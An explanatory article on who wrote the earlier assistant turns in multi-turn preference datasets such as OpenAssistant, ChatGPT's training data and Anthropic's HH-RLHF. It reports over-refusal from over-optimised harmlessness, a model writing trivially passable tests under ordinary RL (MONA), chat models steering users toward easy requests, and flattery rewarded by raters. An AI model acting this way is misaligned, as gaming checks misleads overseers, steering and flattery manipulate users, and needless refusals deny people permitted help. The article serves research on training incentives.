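# Who wrote the earlier assistant turns in multi-turn preference datasets

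## What a multi-turn preference example contains

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train the model further, in several stages, to answer questions. Much of post-training uses preference data, which consists of records in which a person or another model has compared two replies and marked the better one.

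Real conversations usually have several turns, so many preference datasets put the two replies being compared at the end of a longer exchange that already includes assistant messages. Those messages may come from a person playing the assistant, a competitor's model, or an earlier version of the model being trained. Who wrote them affects what a model can learn from the data, and in particular whether training could reward a reply for what it leads the user to say next.

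### The training methods

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe as teaching a model to follow instructions, training a reward model on human preferences, and then optimising the first model against the reward model.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions. The developer gathers conversations with good answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers. The model learns by imitating them, without comparing better and worse replies.

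A reward model is a second network, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that takes in a conversation and a reply and outputs a single score. It learns from comparisons, usually using the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B in context x is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

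In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes replies to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. The language model being trained is called the "policy".

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can treat the comparisons as a classification problem and train the policy on them directly, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other one. Developers often want to do this with public datasets, whose replies came from some other model. As a partial fix, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training the starting model on the preferred replies first. This addresses only the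 final replies, not who wrote the earlier assistant messages.

### One example, written out

In an invented example, a user complains that her sourdough bread comes out dense (u1). The assistant blames a short rise and asks how long she leaves the dough (a1). She says four hours, in a cold kitchen (u2). The assistant recommends eight hours at that temperature and offers to work out a timetable (a2). She accepts and says the loaf has to go into the oven at seven in the morning (u3). A rater then compares two candidate replies and picks the one that tells her to mix the dough at eleven the night before over the one that repeats the advice about longer rises.

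The context x is everything before the reply being judged, here (u1, a1, u2, a2, u3). The two candidate replies form a preference pair, one chosen and one rejected, and the training record is the triple (x, chosen, rejected). The rater judges only the two candidates. The context includes the earlier assistant turns, a1 and a2, but the triple does not record who wrote them.

This format is used partly for convenience. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual conversion, in which methods such as DPO take everything up to the last user message as one long context and optimise only the final reply. Rafailov and colleagues treated HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, this way.

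One conversation can also yield several examples. Raters normally compare replies only at the end, according to Lambert, but in some collection schemes they compare replies at every turn and continue the conversation from the chosen one. The developer can then split the bread dialogue into three examples, with contexts (u1), (u1, a1, u2) and (u1, a1, u2, a2, u3). We call this a turn-level split. Here a1 is the chosen reply in the first example and part of the context in the other two.

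### Four questions to ask of a dataset

1. Who wrote a1 and a2?
2. Who selected them, if there were alternatives?
3. Had the user read a1 before writing u2, and a2 before writing u3?
4. Which turns carry training loss?

If a model wrote two versions of a1 and the user picked one, the context reflects the user's taste as well as the model's writing. Lambert relays a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes the prompts should also judge the answers, given the risk that this favours flattery. Splitting the two jobs is awkward in long conversations because someone has to choose a reply immediately so the user can continue.

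The reading order matters because a user's message is often an answer to the assistant. In the bread dialogue, the user wrote u2 only because the assistant asked in a1 how long the dough rises. Suppose someone deletes a1 and has a model write a replacement. The user's answer is still "four hours, in a cold kitchen", whatever the new a1 contains, so the model has to write a turn that leads up to it. The replacement is a back-filled turn. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, took conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, removed the assistant turns, and filled the gaps with a model trained to write assistant replies from user turns alone.

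Training loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and a loss mask determines which tokens count towards it. For supervised fine-tuning on long conversations, Lambert describes two common choices, counting only the final assistant reply or counting every assistant reply. When only the final reply counts, a1 and a2 still matter because they are part of the context from which the policy generates that reply. If a2 contains a mistake, the example can teach the policy how to continue after such a mistake without teaching it to make one.

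### Possible authors, and how far the policy reaches

Five kinds of author cover the cases.

| Author of a1 and a2 | How the turns came about | Influence of the policy's line of models on the context |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Someone played the assistant | None |
| Another developer's model | People chatted with it, or a script generated the conversation | None |
| An earlier version | A previous checkpoint or training round talked with users or raters | Between rounds |
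| The current policy | The model in training held the conversation during the run | Within the run |
| A back-filling model | A model wrote the turns after the user's messages already existed | On the assistant's turns at most, never on the user's |

Between-round influence means that one version's outputs become contexts for training the next. Those contexts are fixed before the new run starts, and the new policy can't change them, so they are logged contexts even though an earlier version wrote them. Within-run influence requires the policy to hold conversations during training, either with live people or with a user simulator (a language model that plays the user), so that its own a1 and the user's reply become the context for its a2. These are self-generated contexts. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using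 "Static Context RL" for training on fixed logs and "Interactive RL" for training on conversations that the policy takes part in.

The term "on-policy" doesn't reliably show who wrote the earlier assistant turns. Strictly, it means data from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people use it more loosely for preference data, to mean data from the current family of models, which would include an earlier version. The term can also describe only the compared replies, not the context. In the standard single-turn setup, as Gao and colleagues describe it, both replies come from the policy and the context comes from an offline dataset. A developer could truthfully call such a pair on-policy even if another company's model wrote a1 and a2.

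### Why authorship matters

With logged contexts, each reply is a one-step choice. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner observes a situation, takes one action, receives a reward, and then faces a new situation that does not depend on that action. Standard RLHF has this form because, as Lambert writes, a finished reply "does not define the next prompt". After the policy writes its bread timetable and receives a score, the next context might be another user's question about tax.

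The chosen and rejected replies share the context x, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends only on x. So if a2 steered the whole conversation in a better direction, its contribution is added equally to both replies' scores and cancels out.

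Once replies shape later contexts, a model's behaviour changes its own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their running example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its readership until clicks are easy to predict, for instance by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

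Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that a chat model can similarly raise its average success by suggesting easy follow-up tasks, much as a2 offers a timetable in the bread dialogue. In Li's hypothetical example, two models both succeed on 90 percent of routine writing requests, but on difficult ones the weaker model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the stronger one 70 percent. Because the stronger model's first drafts are excellent, eight in nine of its users who continue bring a difficult request, compared with one in nine for the weaker model. The stronger model therefore succeeds on 72.2 percent of second turns and the weaker one on 83.3 percent. The example is about comparing models in live tests, but it shows how a score averaged over turns can favour the model whose users make easier requests.

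A policy has an incentive to steer a conversation only if its replies influence later contexts and training credits those replies with later rewards. If training scores a2 on a2 alone, it gives a2 no credit for bringing about an easy u3, even when the policy wrote the whole conversation itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores an action on the sum of present and future rewards, gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward. An agent trained on one step at a time has no such incentive beyond the current step.

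One of their experiments tests this fairly cleanly. A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them, so its first output became the context for its second. The model wrote its own context under both ordinary reinforcement learning and the one-step method, but the one-step method gave the tests no credit for the later success of the code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under the one-step method it did not, and its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

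Developers may have good reasons to credit earlier replies for later results, though. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes comparing whole conversations because the value of an early reply may show only later. Such training should reward a clarifying question like a1. In the same way, it would reward a reply that nudges the user towards easy requests.

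One-step scoring also does not always prevent a model from learning behaviour that raises its later scores. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present (the behaviour would raise performance) from one that is revealed (the learner would pick up the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience) and one that the learner actually pursues. Short-sighted training is supposed to keep the incentive from being revealed. They tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a full point next round, so an agent that cares only about the present should defect. A plain learner that gave no weight to the future did defect, but when the researchers trained many copies in parallel and periodically overwrote the worst performers with copies of the best, cooperation often appeared. Q-learning,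 another standard algorithm, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs without this selection, because its current and previous moves tended to match.

These were toy environments without a language model, but a developer who trains several versions on logged contexts and keeps the one that does best with live users also runs an outer loop of selection. That loop could assign some credit for influence between rounds, which no single run does, though how much is unknown.

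A one-step horizon also does not rule out influence on people in general. Flattery is rewarded within a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot fix it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example where the short horizon causes the problem. A recommender that looks one step ahead always serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead stops because disillusioned users would reduce its later reward.

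## OpenAssistant and ChatGPT's trainers: assistant turns written by people

Volunteers began building OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset, in January 2023, writing both the user's messages and the assistant's. OpenAI had already paid trainers to write both sides of conversations for part of ChatGPT's data. Both datasets also contain some model-written text.

### How the volunteers built the dataset

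*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application through which more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user (called the "prompter"), label a message for spam and quality, or rank several assistant replies to the same message.

Each writing task covered a single message, so the project lost little when a volunteer left. This also means that a1 and a2 can have different authors, as can u1 and u2.

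OpenAssistant's messages form conversation trees. The root of each tree is the opening prompt, and each message can have several replies from the opposite role. Any path from the root down to a message is a valid conversation, which the project calls a thread. Several volunteers ranked each set of replies to the same message. The project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that accepts the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would create a cycle.

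The first release holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 69,614 of them from the assistant role. English and Spanish make up about 71 percent. The messages belong to 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of these contain only an opening prompt. Köpf and colleagues count 10,968 trees as complete. The default download has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages. A second release, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, runs to November 2023 and has 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages.

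### One tree and its preference pairs

One English tree in the default download opens with a request (u1) for a short introduction to monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Volunteers wrote three answers, here labelled A, B and C, and ranked them in that order. Prompters then followed up on all three.

| Context | Replies, best first | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | A, B, C | A over B, A over C, B over C |
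| u1, A, "Now explain it to a dog" | None | None |
| u1, B, a question about how to fight back | None | None |
| u1, C, a request for regulatory options | D, E, F | D over E, D over F, E over F |
| u1, C, a request for historical examples | G | None |

K ranked siblings give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so three siblings give three pairs. The project trained its reward models on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, averaging over the pairs that share a context.

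This tree yields six pairs. Three of them have an earlier assistant turn in the context, and in all three that turn is C, the answer the volunteers liked least. The favourite, A, leads only to the request about the dog, which nobody answered. In a Spanish tree about Piaget's stages of child development, the first- and second-ranked answers also stop after one follow-up, while the third-ranked answer continues for several turns.

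In these two trees, conversations continued below low-ranked messages, though two trees can't show how common this is. The project's published collection settings don't tie continuation to rank, and they steer volunteers towards messages that have few replies so far. Deletion does protect contexts. Köpf and colleagues explain that when a message is deleted, everything below it has to be deleted too, so a deleted a1 should not survive as the context for an a2.

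The application offered a thread, and a volunteer prompter wrote the next message. The prompter did not choose a1 from a set of alternatives either, so the context doesn't reflect the prompter's preferences.

The prompter had read a1 and, under the guidelines, was supposed to write a sensible follow-up. But the follow-ups are somewhat artificial, because the project wanted variety and encouraged prompters to change their request or take the conversation in a new direction. In the monopsony tree, the same account wrote answer A and then asked for the version for a dog.

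### Top-ranked turns or all of them

Which of these earlier turns reach a model depends on the code that loads the data.

OpenAssistant (2023) published an export of only the best threads, containing 12,947 training conversations. Köpf and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Falcon, an openly available 40-billion-parameter model, on top-ranked threads alone. For another version, they mixed in other datasets and allowed the top two replies. Keeping only top-ranked replies would reduce the monopsony tree to the opening question, A, and a follow-up with no answer, leaving no multi-turn pairs.

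Without such a rule, a loader keeps every branch. The project's own loading code has an optional rank limit, which grgau, Pitters and Köpf left off by default in *Add data loader for HF oasst1*. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* (2025) doesn't check ranks at all. It downloads the file of all trees, including those the project abandoned for low quality and those that moderators halted, and turns every path from the root to a final message into a training conversation. It discards only opening prompts that have no reply. (NVIDIA also reused OpenAssistant when it built HelpSteer2.) Two developers could therefore both truthfully report training on OpenAssistant and have quite different assistant turns in their contexts.

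The default download isn't perfectly clean. In *Where is the missing data?*, avacaondata asked why it was so much smaller than the advertised 161,443 messages, and a maintainer called the choice of default arbitrary. Another user then pointed out that even the finished trees contained some deleted or unreviewed messages. The second release's statistics list 4,376 deleted messages among its 135,174. A maintainer advised ignoring them, or possibly using them as extra bad examples for a reward model or DPO, which would put them in the rejected slot of a pair rather than in the context.

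### How far "human-written" holds

Köpf and colleagues count 8,576 messages, about 5 percent of the total, as synthetic. They don't break these down by role. If all were assistant messages, they would make up 12 percent of the assistant messages in the dataset.

Each message has one field for whether it is synthetic and another for the name of the model. The sample message on OpenAssistant's dataset card is synthetic and, judging by the model name, was apparently written by an early fine-tuned OpenAssistant model. A context containing that message would involve between-round influence if the OpenAssistant project used it, but for NVIDIA or anyone else the message comes from another developer's model.

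These marked messages are easy to avoid because the default training split contains none. They are in the fuller files, such as the one NVIDIA's loader reads without checking the mark. OpenAssistant may have trained on some of them too. Several of its earlier configurations read files with "synth" in their names until grgau and colleagues switched them to the default dataset, but the file names don't show which messages the training code kept.

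Unmarked model text is the harder problem. ChatGPT was new and popular while the volunteers were writing, and pasting its answers was an easy way to earn points on the project's leaderboards. The guidelines forbade this, and the organisers banned people they caught and deleted their contributions. They also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but this could also flag human writing, because the guidelines asked volunteers to remind users, on risky subjects, that the assistant was a language model. The organisers acknowledged that some ChatGPT text would get through, and nobody has published an estimate of how much. Köpf and colleagues call the unmarked messages "human-submitted", which is more accurate than "human-written".

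Two replies in the monopsony tree are suspicious. Reply F answers a question about regulating employers with remarks on keeping two pieces of program code in one file. Reply G answers a request for historical examples with the death date of the painter Bouguereau. Both read like answers to someone else's question, pasted in by mistake or to collect points, though both are labeled as not synthetic. Each is the last turn in its branch, so neither is part of a context. But the account that submitted them also submitted C, which is part of the context for both, and it is impossible to tell from the record whether a person composed C.

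### ChatGPT's two kinds of author

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in only two paragraphs of its launch post, but specified who wrote what.

For ChatGPT's supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. In the bread dialogue, a trainer would have typed the complaint about the dense loaf, the advice about rising times, and every later turn. OpenAI gave the trainers model-written suggestions to help them write their replies. It didn't report which model produced the suggestions or how much of the wording the trainers kept, so even these turns may be partly model-written. OpenAI then converted data from InstructGPT, a related model trained to follow single instructions, into dialogue form and mixed it with the trainers' conversations.

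For the ranking data, by contrast, trainers chatted with the chatbot, which wrote its own side of the conversation. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. If OpenAI picked the reply to u3, the message about the seven o'clock deadline, the context is (u1, a1, u2, a2, u3), and the chatbot wrote a1 and a2. If OpenAI picked a1, the context is just u1, and the example leaves out the rest of the conversation.

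Within a single pipeline, people wrote the assistant turns in the demonstrations, and a model wrote those in the ranking contexts. The trainer read each chatbot message before answering it, so a leading a1 could shape everything after it. The rankings didn't affect the conversation because they were made after it ended. No user answered the alternatives that OpenAI sampled.

OpenAI repeated the process several times. It didn't say which version of the model trainers talked to in each round, but that version had to exist before anyone could rank its messages or train on the result. The contexts are therefore logged, with between-round influence, not self-generated. OpenAI also didn't report where the contexts for the final reinforcement learning stage came from, so it is unknown who wrote the earlier assistant turns in them.

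### What changes when a person wrote the context

When people write the context, the policy has no influence on it. This remained true in OpenAssistant's reinforcement learning stage, because the policy replied to prompts that had no answer yet and no prompter responded to its replies.

The drawback is that the policy learns to continue conversations it would not have had. Some of the differences are plain errors. In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, only 59 percent agreed that the messages they saw while rating or ranking were of really high quality. Others are differences in style. Köpf and colleagues relay reports from users that the resulting models sound less robotic than commercial ones, and they note that a small number of heavy contributors wrote a significant share of the data. Since volunteers worked one message at a time, the assistant's author can also change between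 a1 and a2 within a thread, changing its tone and level of knowledge. A deployed model reads earlier turns that it wrote itself, with its own habits and mistakes, and human-written contexts don't train it to continue from those.

The human who writes an assistant turn may also know things the model doesn't. OpenAI observed that supervised training misleads a model because the best answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the human demonstrator knows. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open source models* relays John Schulman's version of the argument, that a model trained to give an answer it has no knowledge of may at best memorise that answer and at worst learn to answer whether or not it knows. This applies to a1 when a1 carries training loss. When a1 is only context, the effect is milder, and the policy can build on a fact from the human that it could not have produced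 itself.

It is unclear how much any of this harms models in practice. Köpf and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not improve their models as uniformly as OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. They compared two models based on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, one with supervised training only and one with reinforcement learning as well. The model with reinforcement learning scored higher in head-to-head comparisons judged by a language model (1068 against 979 on an Elo scale), lower on HumanEval, a programming test (0.15 against 0.20), and about the same on two other benchmarks.

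Köpf and colleagues suspected that their ranking data explained the result. OpenAI's labellers had ranked replies written by its own supervised model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that people submitted. That explanation concerns the replies being compared more than the turns before them, and the two projects also used different base models and raters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human-written contexts. Köpf and colleagues planned to test their explanation by collecting rankings of their own models' replies.

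## Anthropic's HH-RLHF: successive versions of the developer's own model

OpenAI disclosed that a chatbot wrote the assistant's side of the conversations used to collect rankings for ChatGPT, but did not say which version of the chatbot. Anthropic used a similar method, named the kind of model used at each stage, and published the data as HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. By late 2024, the dataset had more than 1,000 citations and developers had trained more than 200 models on it, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024).

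### How a conversation grew

A crowdworker types a message and sees two replies, which may come from the same model or from two different ones. She picks one, and the conversation continues from it. The other stays in the data as the rejected reply in the pair. In the bread dialogue, the worker would complain about her dense loaf, read two versions of a1, and write u2 in reply to the one she picked.

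Anthropic ran two versions of this task. For the helpfulness data, workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply.

Bai and colleagues report that a conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so conversations are split by turn into separate examples. Only the first comparison in a conversation has no earlier assistant turn, so roughly three quarters of the comparisons have at least one. Early turns also appear in more examples than late ones, which is one reason to heed Lambert's warning that unrolling conversations carelessly can bias the training data.

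Workers also marked how strongly they preferred one reply. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally. But a worker with no real preference presumably still had to pick a reply to continue. If so, some earlier assistant turns in the contexts were chosen almost at random, and the comparisons that selected them were not used for training.

### The models on the other end

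At the start of the project, Anthropic had only one model to offer the workers, a context-distilled language model with 52 billion parameters. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had been given a certain prompt. Anthropic's prompt contained sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The team recorded the model's next-token predictions with the prompt, then trained the model to make the same predictions without it.

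Later, the team added rejection sampling. The context-distilled model usually wrote 16 candidate replies, a reward model scored them, and the worker saw only the one with the highest score. In the last phase, workers mostly talked to models trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues divide the data by these phases.

| Tranche | Author of the replies and of the earlier assistant turns | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
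|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Context-distilled model, with a reward model choosing among its samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, refreshed roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Nearly all of these models had 52 billion parameters. A very small part of the data came from smaller models, because Anthropic also used the interface to compare models of different sizes.

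In the rejection-sampling tranche, an earlier assistant turn was selected twice. The reward model scored it above about 15 other samples, and then the worker chose it over one other reply. Because the reward model was trained on the base tranche, the preferences of the workers who labelled that tranche also influenced which replies later workers could choose from.

In the online tranche, a1 and a2 can come from different models within one conversation. Anthropic often deployed several RLHF models at once, partly to compare them and partly in the hope of collecting more varied data. When two models competed, each wrote one reply per turn, and the worker chose which one stayed in the conversation. The earlier assistant turns can therefore alternate between Anthropic models trained on different amounts of data, or on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

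About 95 percent of the red-teaming comparisons in the table come from the base tranche, so the context-distilled model wrote almost all the assistant turns in the red-team contexts. Anthropic's later models, which had been trained on human preferences, talked to workers who wanted help. Each version therefore influenced the next almost entirely through helpfulness conversations.

### Why red-team conversations got worse

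Continuing the conversation from the chosen response has opposite effects in the two tasks. Bai and colleagues write that helpfulness conversations go "up" in desirability and red-teaming conversations go "down".

Suppose a red-teamer asks for help planning a bank robbery. One candidate for a1 declines, and the other discusses which banks have weak security. The red-teamer picks the second reply, because it is more harmful, and asks a follow-up question. The two candidates for a2 then continue a conversation in which the assistant has already started to cooperate.

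The red-teaming labels are also reversed for training. A harmlessness reward model has to score the less harmful reply higher, so the reply that the red-teamer picked becomes the rejected one. The earlier assistant turns in the red-teaming data are therefore rejected replies, whereas those in the helpfulness data won their own comparisons. The user never responds to the less harmful reply. If the model had declined to help with the robbery and asked what was going on, the data would contain that reply but nothing after it.

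Descriptions of the dataset sometimes misstate which response the workers chose. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) says they elicited harmful responses and then chose the more harmless of each pair. That procedure would have produced contexts that improve from turn to turn.

Anthropic noticed the consequences in its own models at an earlier stage of the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A model can easily learn to score well on red-team prompts by saying little more than "I can't answer that". The researchers would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, which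 they call a "hostage negotiator".

They say this was hard to learn because of how the data was collected. Workers picked the more harmful reply, so the models "never learned what a *sophisticated* response to a harmful query might be like" beyond the first turn. The data contained examples of what to avoid in a conversation that had already gone wrong, but little guidance on how to improve it.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the design of the task and the distribution of reward scores, not on an experiment that changed the selection rule. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper tail of the scores in the red-teaming data, where there were few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range of the helpfulness data.

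Chehbouni and colleagues later checked the quality of the favoured replies by hand-labelling a random sample of about 4,200 of the 42,000 harmlessness conversations marked as chosen. The assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the harm in only 11.8 percent of them. In 44.5 percent, it was harmless only because it failed to give a proper answer, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse.

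These figures are consistent with contexts deteriorating, but also with a base model that answered red-teamers badly from the first turn. A breakdown by turn would help to separate the two explanations, but Chehbouni and colleagues gave each conversation a single label. The earlier replies in these conversations are unlikely to be any better, since workers judged them *more* harmful than the alternatives.

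Anthropic partly fixed the exaggerated refusals by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It also planned to have workers choose the best reply in future red-teaming. In early trials, workers who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused when they had to pick the least harmful reply.

### Whether the prompt writer should judge the replies

That confusion is relevant to the question, inspired by Schulman, of whether one person should both write the prompt and judge the replies. In HH-RLHF, the same worker wrote the prompts and judged each pair of replies, and those judgments determined which replies became the earlier assistant turns.

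A user who states an opinion in her first message may reward flattery by choosing the reply that agrees with her. By the fourth assistant turn, the context already contains three replies she chose, so both the conversation and her label on the fourth pair may be biased towards her views. A separate judge would have less stake in whether the replies agree with the user.

Some evidence suggests that the workers' labels were unreliable, but it doesn't show that flattery was the reason. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects. They had told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Honest disagreement when two replies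 were close in quality would also lower the agreement rate.

The person who asked a question knows what she wanted. Bai and colleagues conjectured that workers who wrote well and held more interesting conversations would also be better judges, so they checked workers' writing instead of filtering them by label quality. They started with roughly 20 prolific workers who had produced about 80 percent of the data so far. If the conjecture is wrong, the taste of a fairly small group shaped the contexts as well as the labels.

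Lambert raises the need to keep a conversation moving. That is a good reason for the writer to choose the reply that continues it, but her choice doesn't have to be the training label. Someone else could judge the stored pair later, much as Anthropic's researchers did with their 320 comparisons. In red-teaming, this would also let the attacker focus on attacking while another person looks for the best reply.

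Having a second person judge the replies would remove the writer's bias from the labels but not from the contexts, since the writer would still choose which a1 stayed in the conversation. OpenAI's method for ChatGPT avoids that problem because the chatbot gave the trainer a single reply at each turn and OpenAI sampled the alternatives later. However, each conversation then yields fewer comparisons unless the developer samples alternatives at several turns.

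### What a pair records

Bai and colleagues use the same format as the bread example. Each pair consists of a dialogue that ends with a human turn and two possible responses to it, so the two sides share every turn but the last. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same structure.

Pairs aren't labeled with the model that wrote each earlier turn, but the tranche narrows the possibilities. The context-distilled model wrote both a1 and a2 in a base conversation, while any of several RLHF models could have written either turn in an online conversation.

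*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) could easily mislead a reader about who wrote these contexts, because it says that early turns in preference datasets are often "human-generated" and cites HH-RLHF as one of the datasets. The paper gives this as its reason for reusing the openings of existing conversations to make preference pairs that differ over several turns. Its method cuts a conversation at a random turn and has a language model continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant, with hidden instructions that make one version worse.

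For HH-RLHF, that is true of the user's messages but not the assistant's. Bai and colleagues describe the responses as model-generated and say they trained their reward models only on model-generated samples. A few lines later, Li and colleagues call the openings "human-curated", which is accurate, because a person steered every conversation and picked every assistant turn. They also call them high-quality, which does not fit the red-team half, where the person picked the more harmful response.

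The slip has little effect on their results, because they took the openings for their training data from Skywork and used HH-RLHF only for test prompts. But a reader who relied on the remark would think that people wrote most of the earlier assistant turns, as in OpenAssistant, and would not realize that one of Anthropic's early models wrote a1 and a2.

Bai and colleagues also report one set of conversations in which people wrote the assistant turns. They hired professional writers to compose near-ideal dialogues, removed the final assistant reply, and had their models write a new one. In one dialogue, the writer had the assistant ask whether the user meant "gaol" or "goal" earlier in the conversation. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to the writers' own 56 percent of the time. This test of finished models was separate from the three tranches.

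For any other developer, the earlier assistant turns in HH-RLHF come from someone else's model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, uses 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts in its last reinforcement learning stage. The policy writes new replies to these prompts, and an open reward model scores them. *Rufus-Air* uses HH-RLHF's own replies and labels only to analyze the data. It correctly calls the new replies on-policy, but any assistant turns already in the prompts came from Anthropic models that are now more than four years old.

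The user turns in these contexts are also unusual. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, with the assistant's replies hidden. It was right 53 percent of the time overall, compared with 14 percent for guessing. For HH-RLHF conversations it was right 86 percent of the time, the highest rate for any collection. HH-RLHF is the only one of the seven in which paid workers followed task instructions, though Suh and Chang didn't isolate the cause of the higher rate.

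### From comparisons to reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues first trained a reward model on the comparisons. They then removed the two responses from each comparison and gave the remaining dialogue to the policy as a prompt. Their main runs used 137,000 such prompts from the "static" data, which combines the base and rejection-sampling tranches.

That number supports the turn-level reading. The static tranches contain about 140,000 comparisons, which would come from about 35,000 conversations at four comparisons each. To get 137,000 prompts, Anthropic must have used nearly every context as a separate prompt, including several overlapping ones from the same conversation.

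The team generated another 369,000 prompts by prompting a large language model with about ten good human queries at a time. If these were single opening messages, as the description suggests, nearly three quarters of the prompts had no earlier assistant turns, and a1 and a2 would have shaped the reward model's training more than the policy's.

Bai and colleagues write that, in reinforcement learning terms, each response is a "timestep" and a full conversation is one "trajectory", which could suggest that the policy held whole conversations. In ordinary usage, a trajectory with several timesteps would mean that the policy wrote the earlier replies in its context and that later rewards counted towards those replies.

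According to an appendix, the policy learned to write only "one response following each prompt", though the prompt could contain several turns. Bai and colleagues planned to train policies to write several turns in future work, which they explain would need a separate model to play the human. So the contexts were logged, and each trajectory contained a single action by the policy. The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, was 1, but it had no effect because there were no later turns.

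This set-up didn't directly reward the policy for steering the user, but the labels could still have reflected some preference about later turns. The reply a worker picked was also the one she would answer next, so she may have favoured replies that were easy or interesting to continue from. A red-teamer had an even clearer reason to pick the reply that left an opening for the next attack. Bai and colleagues asked workers only which reply was more helpful or more harmful, and didn't test whether they thought ahead. If workers did, the reward model would have learned something about how replies affect later turns, and one-step training would have passed it on to the policy.

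Every RLHF run began from a context-distilled model. The 52-billion-parameter version had written the assistant turns in the base tranche, so the logged contexts initially resembled the largest policies' own writing. Their style moved away from those contexts as training changed them. Smaller policies were replying to a much larger model's conversations from the first step.

During training, Anthropic used its reward model to score each snapshot of the policy on held-out prompts, and these scores predicted bigger improvements than crowdworkers found when they chatted with the snapshots. Bai and colleagues name the difference in contexts as one cause. On the held-out prompts, the policy added one reply to a conversation whose earlier assistant turns came from other models, while in the live tests the two models under comparison wrote every assistant turn. When the researchers ran the reward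 model on the live conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared.

This is some of the most direct evidence in the HH-RLHF work that the source of a context matters, but it doesn't measure the effect of authorship alone, because the workers' messages also differed between the two sets of conversations.

### What "online" meant

Bai and colleagues call their last phase "iterated online RLHF". The team trained the best policy it could, had workers compare that policy's replies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Meta later worked in similar rounds for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

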